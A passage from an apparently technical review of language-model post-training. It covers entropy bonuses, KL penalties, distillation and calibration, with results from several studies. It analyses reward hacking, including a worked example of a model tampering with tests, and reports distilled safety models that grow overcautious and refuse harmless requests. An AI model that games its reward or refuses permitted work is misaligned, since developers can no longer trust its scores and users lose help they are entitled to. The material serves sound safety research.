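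An entropy bonus doesn't use the reference model, so it also loses the evidence that model provides about exploits. In the earlier example, where tampering with the tests earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.8, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 led to tampering in 36% of answers. An entropy bonus of the same weight raises this to 98%, if we treat each behavior as one string and ignore nonsense, because the bonus ignores the original 99-to-1 odds in favor of honesty. If honest work can instead be written as 100 different programs, tampering falls to 35%. The bonus favors behaviors that can be written in many ways, whether or not they are safe.

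### Testing the bonus against a reward model

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty. They started from SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and works well without a reference model. They proved that SimPO's objective can be derived from a form of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, then tested whether the same idea works when the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them.

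They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. In place of a KL penalty, they changed each summary's reward to

$$r(x, y) - \frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is its length in tokens, so that less likely summaries earned more. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' summaries, written with greedy decoding, with reference summaries.

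Before reinforcement learning, the 1B model won 30–35% of these comparisons. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where a KL penalty works well, every bonus weight led to over-optimization. At a tenth of that rate, the runs without over-optimization won about 50–55%. A run with no bonus won about 50%, so the bonus explains little of the improvement.

The 2.8B model did worse, and none of its runs without a KL penalty beat the starting model, even at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-8}$. With a KL penalty, training succeeded at a learning rate 20 times as high. Lowering the clipping limit from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 did not help either. The KL divergence from the reference model grew almost linearly for both model sizes and ended at nearly the same value, but only the larger model collapsed, so a developer can't rely on one KL value as a safe limit for every model.

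Entropy fell and then stabilized in the successful runs, but rose in the over-optimized ones. Çağatan and Akgün take this to mean that entropy makes reward hacking worse. The correlation doesn't prove that, because entropy rises when a model drifts into disordered text, whatever caused the drift. The correlation does show that high entropy doesn't mean a model has avoided exploiting its reward.

With the sign reversed to reward low entropy, the 1B model trained well at the higher learning rate, where the bonus for high entropy had failed. The 2.8B model either learned very little or over-optimized, depending on the weight given to the low-entropy reward. Neither raising nor lowering entropy reliably substituted for staying near the reference model.

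This is direct evidence against using an entropy bonus as protection, but the study used only two small models from a family released in 2023, one dataset and one AI judge. Çağatan and Akgün say limited computing power kept them from testing larger models.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study on a larger model, but it does not settle the matter. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs with DPO, using three strengths of DPO's pull toward the reference model. They then trained each version against a group of small reward models and used accuracy on grade-school mathematics as the true reward. Their measure of hacking damage rose with the strength of the pull, from 31 to 43 to 146. They attribute the increase to lower entropy, which would suggest that sharper models are easier to lead into exploits.

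The measurements don't support that explanation. The three versions had nearly identical entropies before the second stage, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one gained entropy during it. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The strength of the KL penalty in the second stage also differed between the versions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the first stage. The normalized proxy reward was below the normalized true reward for most of training, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in reward hacking.

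### The case for entropy terms

Developers use entropy bonuses more often to keep a model exploring and prevent entropy collapse than to make it safer. A bonus often helps in robotics and games, where an agent typically chooses among far fewer actions than a language model does. In language models, it has little benefit and a large risk of producing nonsense.

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound on the reward that a model trained with an entropy bonus may lose. One term of it is

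$$\alpha\left(T \log |V| - \log |Y^*|\right)$$

where $T$ is the maximum answer length, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $|Y^*|$ is the number of best answers. The expression in parentheses is the logarithm of the ratio of possible answers to best ones, so the cost grows as answers get longer or good ones get rarer. In an artificial task with 100,000 possible actions, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

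Bonuses can do more harm in longer answers because small errors accumulate. If a bonus moves just 0.1% of the probability at each position to tokens that ruin the answer, the chance of avoiding them all is 97% for an answer of 32 tokens, 60% for 512 tokens and 0.03% for 8,192 tokens. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Mild bonuses improved accuracy with a limit of 32 tokens, but with 512 tokens even the mildest no longer helped, and a bonus weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 64% to almost zero.

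The right weight for the entropy bonus also depends on the training data. In *Magistral*, a report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning models, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the bonus on a 3B model. On mathematics problems, entropy fell despite the bonus, but when they added programming problems and kept the same weight, entropy exploded. They dropped the bonus and instead controlled entropy by adjusting the upper clipping limit between 26% and 28%. They also removed the KL penalty, which they found mainly held back training. Their rewards came from programs that checked answers, so these results are weak evidence about whether training with a learned reward model needs the penalty.

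Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similarly narrow margin in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy regularization weight of 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40. The model's probabilities for the first token became nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and its solutions became meaningless text. A weight of 0.001 did not cause this.

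Several groups reward randomness only among plausible tokens. Shen calculates entropy over the model's most likely tokens and automatically adjusts the bonus's weight to keep that entropy within a chosen range. Jiang and colleagues also restrict the bonus to the positions where the model is most uncertain, and they reward the model for staying near its initial entropy rather than for increasing entropy without limit. On five mathematics tests, their method averaged 46.1% accuracy, compared with 44.5% with an ordinary entropy bonus and 44.2% with no bonus.

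Huang, Lu and colleagues tried two versions, one limited to the top two tokens and the other to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. The table compares the second version with an ordinary bonus and with PPO alone. The last column shows the average score from a learned reward model, which uses a different scale for each model size.

| Model and method | Competition mathematics | Countdown | Preference reward |
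|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no bonus | 57.0% | 64.1% | 3.24 |
| 1.5B, ordinary bonus | 56.6% | 63.2% | 3.19 |
| 1.5B, plausible tokens only | 58.3% | 67.0% | 3.88 |
| 7B, no bonus | 73.5% | 72.4% | 2.88 |
| 7B, ordinary bonus | 73.7% | 72.6% | 2.87 |
| 7B, plausible tokens only | 74.3% | 75.3% | 3.03 |

The restricted bonus did best in every column, but the gains in the last one are hard to interpret. Huang, Lu and colleagues treat the reward model's score as the truth and leave reward hacking out of scope. They report that the 1.5B reward model's scores range from −3.5 to 4.0, so an average of 3.88 is close to the maximum. The trained model may write excellent answers, or better exploration may have led it to answers that the reward model overrates.

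Restricting the bonus solves the problem of nonsense but does not address exploits. Code that tampers with a test is fluent and plausible, and once training has made it likely, the bonus protects its tokens too. Developers who want exploration can reasonably use such a bonus, but they also need a safeguard against errors in the reward.

### When a KL penalty fails

*GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that a KL penalty doesn't correct a proxy that ranks two equally likely outputs in the wrong order. The penalty also limits an average, whereas a quantilizer limits the increase in probability for every answer. A policy can therefore make a few answers enormously more likely while adding little KL divergence, provided it still gives them rarely. This led to a theoretical objection to relying on the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers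 heavy-tailed reward errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger.

Suppose that reward errors larger than $t$ occur with probability $1/t^2$ under the original model. A policy that raises this probability to $10/t$ gains at least 10 in average reward. At $t = 1{,}000$, the policy gives answers with such errors 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original model is 0.08 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. If the original probability were $e^{-t}$, which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

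With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore get any proxy reward, however high, while behaving almost like the original model, so its true reward need not improve. Kwa and colleagues name this outcome after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove a similar result for choosing at random among answers that score above a rising threshold, which amounts to quantilizing with an ever smaller $q$. The quantilizer's limit on harm still holds for each $q$, but selection eventually brings no benefit.

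When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, they show that weakening the penalty can instead raise the true reward without limit. Their tests of two open reward models mostly pointed to light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

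Rewards with a fixed maximum can't have heavy tails, so this objection doesn't apply to checkers that score answers between 0 and 1. But such rewards can still be exploited. In the tampering example, no reward exceeds 1, yet tampering reaches 99.6% at a penalty weight of 0.02. The favorable theorem doesn't cover this case because the errors occur exactly on the answers that cheat, so they aren't independent of quality.

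A stronger penalty would reduce tampering, but it would also hold back improvements. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers instead correct the reward where it will matter most. Experts who check a model's ordinary answers will rarely see the unusual ones that an AI judge overrates. The researchers therefore estimate the distribution of answers that training against the uncorrected judge would produce, and broaden it to give less likely answers extra weight. Experts label samples from this broadened distribution, and the developers correct the judge before the final training begins.

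In a simplified model, the method needs far fewer labels than ordinary sampling. Suppose 1,000 different bad answers together make up 1% of the original model's output, and each label corrects the judge only on the exact answer labeled. Under the paper's theorems, labeling about 20,000 samples from the broadened distribution is enough to find all the bad answers with 95% confidence. With ordinary samples, even 186,000 labels would leave enough bad answers uncorrected for strong optimization to concentrate on them.

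In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, correcting the reward with broadened samples also led to less reward hacking than correcting it with ordinary samples. The theory assumes that the judge's errors stay within a set limit, which developers usually can't verify. Broadening helps here, but it applies to the answers that experts check. The final model can be as sharp as the corrected reward makes it.

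### Gradient regularization

Another group of methods changes how training moves through the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) look for flat optima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward. They argue that at a sharp optimum, the proxy reward can give similar answers very different scores. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, some of those scores must be wrong, so training should favor flat optima, where the proxy is more likely to be accurate.

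One penalty favors flat optima by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the parameters. Flatness differs from the spread of answers, since a policy can be sharply concentrated on a few answers and still sit at a flat optimum.

The table compares the method with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. It gives a 3B model's win rate on general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, and a 1.5B model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One reward was a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format, and the other was the score from a small AI judge.

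| Training | Instructions, learned reward model | Mathematics, fixed rule | Mathematics, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made a very large difference with the AI judge but almost none with the fixed rule, which is hard to exploit. This helps explain why developers who train on checkable problems often omit the penalty, and why omitting it may be dangerous with learned rewards. In a run without any penalty, a smaller model raised its score from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags while its true accuracy fell.

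Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. On the Reddit summarization task, this raised Pythia-1B's win rate from 62% to 78%, as judged by a larger reward model treated as ground truth. Resets let the policy move further from its starting point. Weakening the KL penalty also allows this, but it did not work as well, so how a policy moves may matter as well as how far. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Restricting updates to directions taken from a clean training run delayed the use of shortcuts on mathematics problems.

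The evidence for gradient regularization comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and its theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues warn that an optimum can be flat and still wrong, in which case their method could encourage reward hacking. This might happen when a policy collapses. Shen proves, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each token choice, that the norm of the gradient is at most twice the entropy. A model that always gives the same exploit has zero entropy and therefore zero gradient, as does a model that always gives the same honest answer.

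## Distillation: copying one model's distribution into another

Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token, whereas rewards, penalties and entropy bonuses change a policy by scoring its outputs. Developers use distillation to fit a large model's abilities into a smaller one, and also to transfer particular behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests. The teacher can be the same model with extra instructions in its prompt. This is called self-distillation, and it trains the model to follow the instructions even when they are absent.

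A perfect copy would be exactly as concentrated as its teacher. Most students are imperfect, and how they differ from the teacher depends partly on the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_{t} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ is the student, $p$ is the model that writes the answers, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $D$ measures the difference between the two next-token distributions. Training is off-policy if the teacher writes the answers and on-policy if the student does. Off-policy training gives the student no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

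$D$ is usually a KL divergence. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$, weights each difference by the teacher's probabilities, while reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)$, weights it by the student's. Fine-tuning on teacher-written text amounts to off-policy distillation with forward KL, even if nobody computes the teacher's probabilities.

Developers often pair reverse KL with on-policy training and forward KL with off-policy training, because over complete answers, reverse KL is an average over the student's text and forward KL is an average over the teacher's. Developers who compute the divergence token by token can use either direction with either model's text. Researchers often change both the direction and the source of the text in the same experiment, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

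### Three answers and two divergences

Suppose a teacher model gives 49.5% probability to each of two acceptable answers and 1% to a harmful one. The table compares two students that copy this distribution imperfectly.

| Policy | Acceptable A | Acceptable B | Harmful | Entropy (nats) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Even student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
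| Concentrated student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.11 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The even student has the lower forward KL, even though it gives the harmful answer 33 times as often as the teacher. This excess hardly affects the divergence because the harmful answer has a weight of only 1%. The concentrated student has a high forward KL because it almost never gives answer B, and that answer alone adds 1.93 nats.

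Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student because the even student's harmful answers add 1.17 nats, while the concentrated student's low probability on answer B adds nothing. Minimizing reverse KL therefore selects a student that is no more harmful than the teacher but almost never gives answer B, one of the two good answers.

Reverse KL protects against harm only if the teacher rarely gives harmful answers. If answer B were the harmful one, a student that gave it 98% of the time would have the same reverse KL of 0.63. The choice between the two divergences also matters only while the student differs from the teacher, because both are lowest when the student copies the teacher perfectly, and near that point they push the student in almost the same direction.

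### How the divergence sets the student's entropy

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove an exact rule for students trained to an optimum of forward KL. Averaged over the training data,

$$H(\pi_S) = H(\pi_T) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

so an imperfect student is always broader than its teacher. The proof uses the fact that multiplying the weights of a model's last layer by a constant has the same effect as changing its temperature. At an optimum, a slight change in temperature cannot reduce the loss. This is possible only if the student's entropy equals its cross-entropy with the teacher, which is the right-hand side of the equation. The even student in the example fits the rule, since 0.74 + 0.36 = 1.10.

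The rule also covers ordinary training on text, where the source of the text is in effect the teacher. In the OLMo 2 open models, entropy closely matched the cross-entropy loss on whatever data each model had last trained on. Entropy fell during supervised fine-tuning because the fine-tuning data varied so little. Forward KL makes a student broader than its teacher, but a student with a narrow teacher can still end up much narrower than it began. This helps explain why supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the lost diversity in the Think version of Olmo 3.

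Reverse KL has no such rule. In a small artificial model, it usually made the student sharper than the teacher, but the student's entropy jumped above the teacher's when the student had too many contexts to learn or the teacher's probabilities were very spread out. Zucchet and Linderman did not see this jump in average entropy when they used reverse KL on language models.

They also tested the effect of the divergence separately from the effect of which model writes the training answers. They distilled three Qwen3 teachers into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems, using all four combinations of forward or reverse KL with answers from the teacher (off-policy) or the student (on-policy). Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the answers. On-policy training gave slightly higher entropy than off-policy training, but this effect was two to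 three times smaller than the effect of the divergence. The low entropy that often follows on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL, although each combination had only one training run.

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base with on-policy reverse KL, then had both models answer problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The next-token entropy was at least 1.0 at 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. A solution could often continue in several ways at these high-entropy positions.

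Jin and colleagues' remedy is to add forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy is above 0.8. Across six mathematics tests, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 points for a 0.6B student and 5.1 points for a 4B student. Average accuracy also rose by one to two points, so the extra variety did not make typical answers less accurate.

### Training selection into the weights

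Distillation can also give a model the benefits of a compute-heavy sampling method, so developers don't have to run that method on every new prompt. For best-of-n, developers draw $n$ answers to each training prompt and fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring one. The implicit teacher is the best-of-n policy, and a student that copied it exactly would produce answers of the same quality with a single sample.

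The student would also copy the policy's mistakes. In the earlier example, where 1% of answers contain a flaw that the reward model scores highest, best-of-16 returns a flawed answer 15% of the time. A student that copied this policy perfectly would do so at the same rate in ordinary samples. Developers could no longer reduce this rate by lowering $n$ when they use the model, because the selection would be part of its weights.

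Repeated selection compounds the problem. A sample from the perfect student falls below quantile $u$ of the original model's answers with probability $u^{16}$. If developers run best-of-16 on this student with the same reward model, the chosen answer falls below $u$ with probability

$$\left(u^{16}\right)^{16} = u^{256}$$

which is exactly best-of-256 on the original model, and it returns a flawed answer 92% of the time. Four rounds of training on best-of-4 winners would have the same result. A value of $n$ that is safe once may therefore be unsafe when developers repeat the process.

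*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model toward a power distribution, which raises the probabilities of complete answers to a power. In its method, on-policy power distillation, the student writes 16 answers in parallel, 64 tokens at a time. A frozen teacher, usually a copy of the student from before training, scores each new block, and the method weights, copies and drops partial answers as in Power-SMC. Training then raises the probability of the finished answers according to their weights.

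More direct training toward likely answers collapsed because short answers had an advantage. The method removes this advantage by continuing to reduce the weight of an answer that ends early, at the average rate of the unfinished answers. An optional anchor uses forward KL to keep each next-token distribution close to the teacher's low-temperature distribution.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured how much sharpening a student had absorbed by comparing the log-probabilities of likely tokens before and after training. They fitted a line to these values, and its slope is the absorbed exponent. A slope of 1 means no sharpening, and a slope of 4 would mean that the student matched the original model at a temperature of 0.25.

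With a target power of 4 and no anchor, a 1.5B student with a 7B teacher reached an exponent of 2.02. An anchor weight of 0.5 reduced this to 1.28 and a weight of 2 to 1.19, while ordinary on-policy distillation gave 1.14. The exponent for the student trained without the anchor was 2.02 on text it wrote itself but only 1.21 on text the untrained model had written, so measuring sharpening on a fixed set of texts could miss most of it.

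On Math-500, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.3% to 73.3% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 without training gave 70.1%, and combining the two gave 78.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model, gained almost nothing from a lower temperature. Removing the method's anchor lowered its score by 4.8 points, probably because the model was already sharp.

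### Does a student inherit exploits?

If a teacher exploits its reward model, an exact copy would do so equally often, even though distillation needs no reward model. An imperfect student could do so more or less often. If the exploit appears in 15% of the teacher's answers, reverse KL favors a student that drops it over one that concentrates on it, but if it appears in 92%, reverse KL favors a student that almost always uses it. Forward KL penalizes a student for dropping either the answers that use the exploit or those that don't.

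There is little direct evidence on whether the choice of divergence affects how much a student inherits its teacher's reward exploitation. On-policy power distillation doesn't use a reward model, so its results aren't evidence about inherited exploitation. Zucchet and Linderman, and separately Jin and colleagues, compared divergences mainly by their effects on entropy, diversity and task performance. A proper test would start with a teacher that has a known exploit, distill it with each of the two divergences, and count how often each student uses the exploit.

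Distillation is safer than training on a reward in one respect, because training longer toward a fixed teacher brings the student closer to that teacher, while training longer on a reward can keep moving a model toward an exploit. This protection weakens if the teacher changes along with the student, as it does in some self-distillation methods. When Zucchet and Linderman used the current student as its own teacher, with hints on how to solve each task, the student's entropy collapsed. Using a slow-moving average of past students as the teacher prevented the collapse.

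### Teaching a model to follow safety rules

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang et al., 2026) uses reverse KL to teach a model written safety rules. Only the teacher has the rules in its prompt. A stronger model writes requests that would break the rules, and the researchers keep those where the rules change the model's behavior most. The student then answers these requests and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

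They argue that a safe student does not need to reproduce every plausible answer from the teacher, but it must avoid answers the teacher is unlikely to give. The three-answer example supports this argument, provided the teacher is already safe. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two columns show how often jailbreaks succeeded, and the third shows how often the model answered harmless requests that look dangerous.

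| Method | WildJailbreak | Fortress | Harmless requests answered | Math-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.3% | 61.0% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Rules in the prompt | 33.3% | 43.2% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 13.7% | 17.8% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| GRPO with a reward based on the rules | 13.2% | 16.4% | 82.0% | 52.4% |
| Reverse-KL self-distillation | 12.4% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

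Distillation was slightly safer than GRPO and refused fewer harmless requests. It was also much safer than the original model with the rules in its prompt, which was roughly its initial teacher. The teacher was a moving average of the student, so it probably became safer during training. Wu and colleagues tested every model with greedy decoding, so these results do not show how often a less likely answer would comply. The main experiments also left out a version trained with forward KL.

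In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did compare the divergences and found that forward KL gave the best average safety and reasoning. They also use on-policy self-distillation, with a frozen teacher whose prompt contains hints to refuse. They train on only about 2% of tokens, mostly those where the teacher would turn toward refusal or name a risk. For example, the student's most likely next word might be "The" where the teacher's is "Wait".

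This result need not contradict the argument for reverse KL. Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 95% and the student gives it 1%, with "The" as the only alternative. The gradient of forward KL pushes up the student's raw score for "Wait" (the number the model converts into a probability) with a strength of 0.94, compared with only 0.07 for reverse KL. But for the even student in the three-answer example, reverse KL pushes the harmful answer down with a strength of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for forward KL. Forward KL may therefore be better at teaching a refusal that the student almost never gives, while reverse KL may be better at removing a harmful answer that the student gives too often.

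Liu and colleagues also found that in on-policy training, the longer the student's unsafe beginning, the less often the teacher could return to a safe answer, even with the hints. They therefore limited the length of the student's answers and raised the limit only when the teacher could recover at least 75% of the time. Training with this limit and only on safety-relevant tokens raised the average rate at which Qwen3-1.7B resisted harmful requests from 54% to 91%. Training on every token of full-length answers raised it to 83%.

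Replacing the teacher with the current student every 100 steps raised the 83% figure to 92%, but it lowered average reasoning accuracy from 60.5% to 55.4%. Updating the teacher during training can therefore make a student safer than the original teacher, with some loss of other abilities.

### Transferring safety from a pretrained teacher

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation can transfer resistance to this weakening. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages into safer text and refusals before pretraining. SafeLM keeps its refusals well after such fine-tuning but has weak general abilities. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a similar model with ordinary pretraining.

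All the models in the table had the same kind of safety training for assistants. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on grade-school mathematics. The attack columns give the average success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, no distillation | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
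| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| SafeLM itself | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |

Before the fine-tuning, the two students of SafeLM were almost equally safe, so a standard safety test would not have shown which one would keep its refusals. Afterward, attacks on the off-policy student succeeded three times as often as attacks on the on-policy student. An on-policy student of an ordinary safety-trained teacher did no better than the off-policy student of SafeLM, so on-policy training alone was not enough.

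Shang and colleagues conclude that the transfer needs on-policy training. However, their on-policy student used reverse KL and their off-policy student used forward KL, so either difference could explain the result. A fair test would also include an on-policy student trained with forward KL and an off-policy student trained with reverse KL.

Another experiment provides weak evidence that reverse KL isn't essential. Llama models tokenize text differently from SafeLM, so Shang and colleagues replaced reverse KL mainly with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. On-policy distillation still lowered attack success after fine-tuning, from 18.7% to 11.6% for a 3B model and from 16.7% to 11.9% for an 8B model. The experiment had no off-policy Llama student for comparison.

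The transferred safety gave limited protection against fine-tuning on unsafe examples. When these made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, attacks on the on-policy SmolLM2 student succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 57% without distillation. At 20% or more, the advantage disappeared, although SafeLM itself remained much safer.

### When safe teachers produce collapsed students

Reverse KL can concentrate a student's outputs on overly cautious responses. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a written set of safety principles to Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads text and images, and used this version to teach the same model without the principles. The student's score on one safety test rose from 68.6% to 99.5%, but its helpfulness win rate against the original model was only 25%, where 50% would mean no change.

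The principles had already made the teacher's answers shorter, less varied and more likely to refuse, and reverse KL concentrated the student further on such answers. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain, as Jin and colleagues propose, broadened the student's distribution and restored both helpful and unsafe answers. The helpfulness win rate rose to 45.9%, but the safety score fell back to 68.5%, which erased the safety gain.

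Wen and colleagues address this by improving the teacher before distillation. They fine-tune it on a mixture of the original model's own answers and safe answers from larger models, with the principles in the prompt. The resulting student had win rates of 77.8% for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness, and scored 98.8% on the same safety test.

Of these studies, this one also comes closest to testing distilled selection, because an AI judge chose the safe answers from those of three larger models. Two of those models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-235B, later judged the student, so the high win rates may partly reflect judges favoring answers like their own, although the original model had rewritten the chosen answers in its own style.

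One of the paper's examples adds to this concern. A user asks whether an object in a picture, a small square with an anarchist symbol, could promote illegal drug use. The original model correctly explains that the symbol is political. The distilled student doesn't recognize the symbol, says the object might be a drug, and advises the user not to touch or taste it. Wen and colleagues present the student's answer as the better one. If their judges rate answers the same way, the student's scores overstate its quality.

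Distillation did seem to limit a different failure, the refusal of safe requests. When Wen and colleagues trained the original model with GRPO and a reward model for safety and helpfulness, its compliance with safe requests on one test fell from 95% to 52%. A student trained with the same reward model and the improved teacher complied with 97%. The pattern was similar on a second model, but GRPO caused no such drop on a third.

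The teacher's own entropy did not predict how its student would behave. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher for five passes through the data instead of two. This teacher still wrote fairly long answers with relatively high entropy, but its student lost much of its diversity, and the student's safety win rate fell from 77.8% to 55.7%. They attribute the collapse to overfitting in the teacher. Another possible factor is that on-policy training uses the teacher's probabilities for continuing text that the student wrote. Those probabilities can be sharply concentrated even when the teacher's own answers are varied.

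## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

Sharpening raises the probability a model assigns to its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the model's confidence becomes equally high for every answer, it can no longer be used to tell which answers need checking.

Researchers use "calibration" for three properties. The probabilities a model assigns to its answers are calibrated if they match how often those answers are right. Confidence stated in words is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers a model calls "80% certain" are right. Samples are calibrated if their frequencies match a distribution stated in the prompt. If a prompt describes a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and asks for one toss, the model should answer "heads" in about 30% of samples, although neither answer is wrong.

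Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated even when its stated confidence is not, and that users normally see only the text. They also reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Measuring calibration

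The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort $N$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by ten percentage points in the first group and matches it in the second. The first group contains 60% of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

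ECE depends on how evaluators group the answers, and a model can score perfectly even if its confidence is uninformative. The model in the example is right 72% of the time overall, so if it gave every answer 72% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help anyone find the mistakes.

AUROC detects this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 0.62, while constant confidence gives 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and both kinds of failure raise it.

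### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

If a calibrated model assigns one answer a 70% probability and the other 30% on each of many two-answer questions, the more likely answer is right 70% of the time. The table shows what happens when evaluators take both the model's answers and its confidence from a sharper distribution.

| Distribution | Confidence in the likelier answer | How often the likelier answer is right | Accuracy of a sampled answer | ECE |
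|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% | 58% | 0 |
| Squared | 84% | 70% | 64% | 0.14 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 70% | 70% | 0.30 |

A sample from the original model is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Squaring the probabilities raises accuracy because the model chooses the better answer more often, but it damages calibration because the model becomes more confident in that answer without any new evidence that it is right.

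Rewarding correct answers also tends to sharpen the output distribution, because a model earns the most reward by always giving the likelier answer, even when the evidence supports only 70% confidence in it.

Developers can avoid the conflict by using one distribution to choose answers and another to estimate confidence. For example, they could decode greedily, which gives 70% accuracy, and report the original 70% as the confidence. The same approach can correct a model that is already overconfident. A temperature of 2 turns the squared distribution of 84/16 back into 70/30 without changing which answer is likelier. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of an RLHF-trained model on several tests.

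However, the same temperature must be used for every question. When each question has two possible answers, changing the temperature cannot change how the model's answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

### When a model is underconfident

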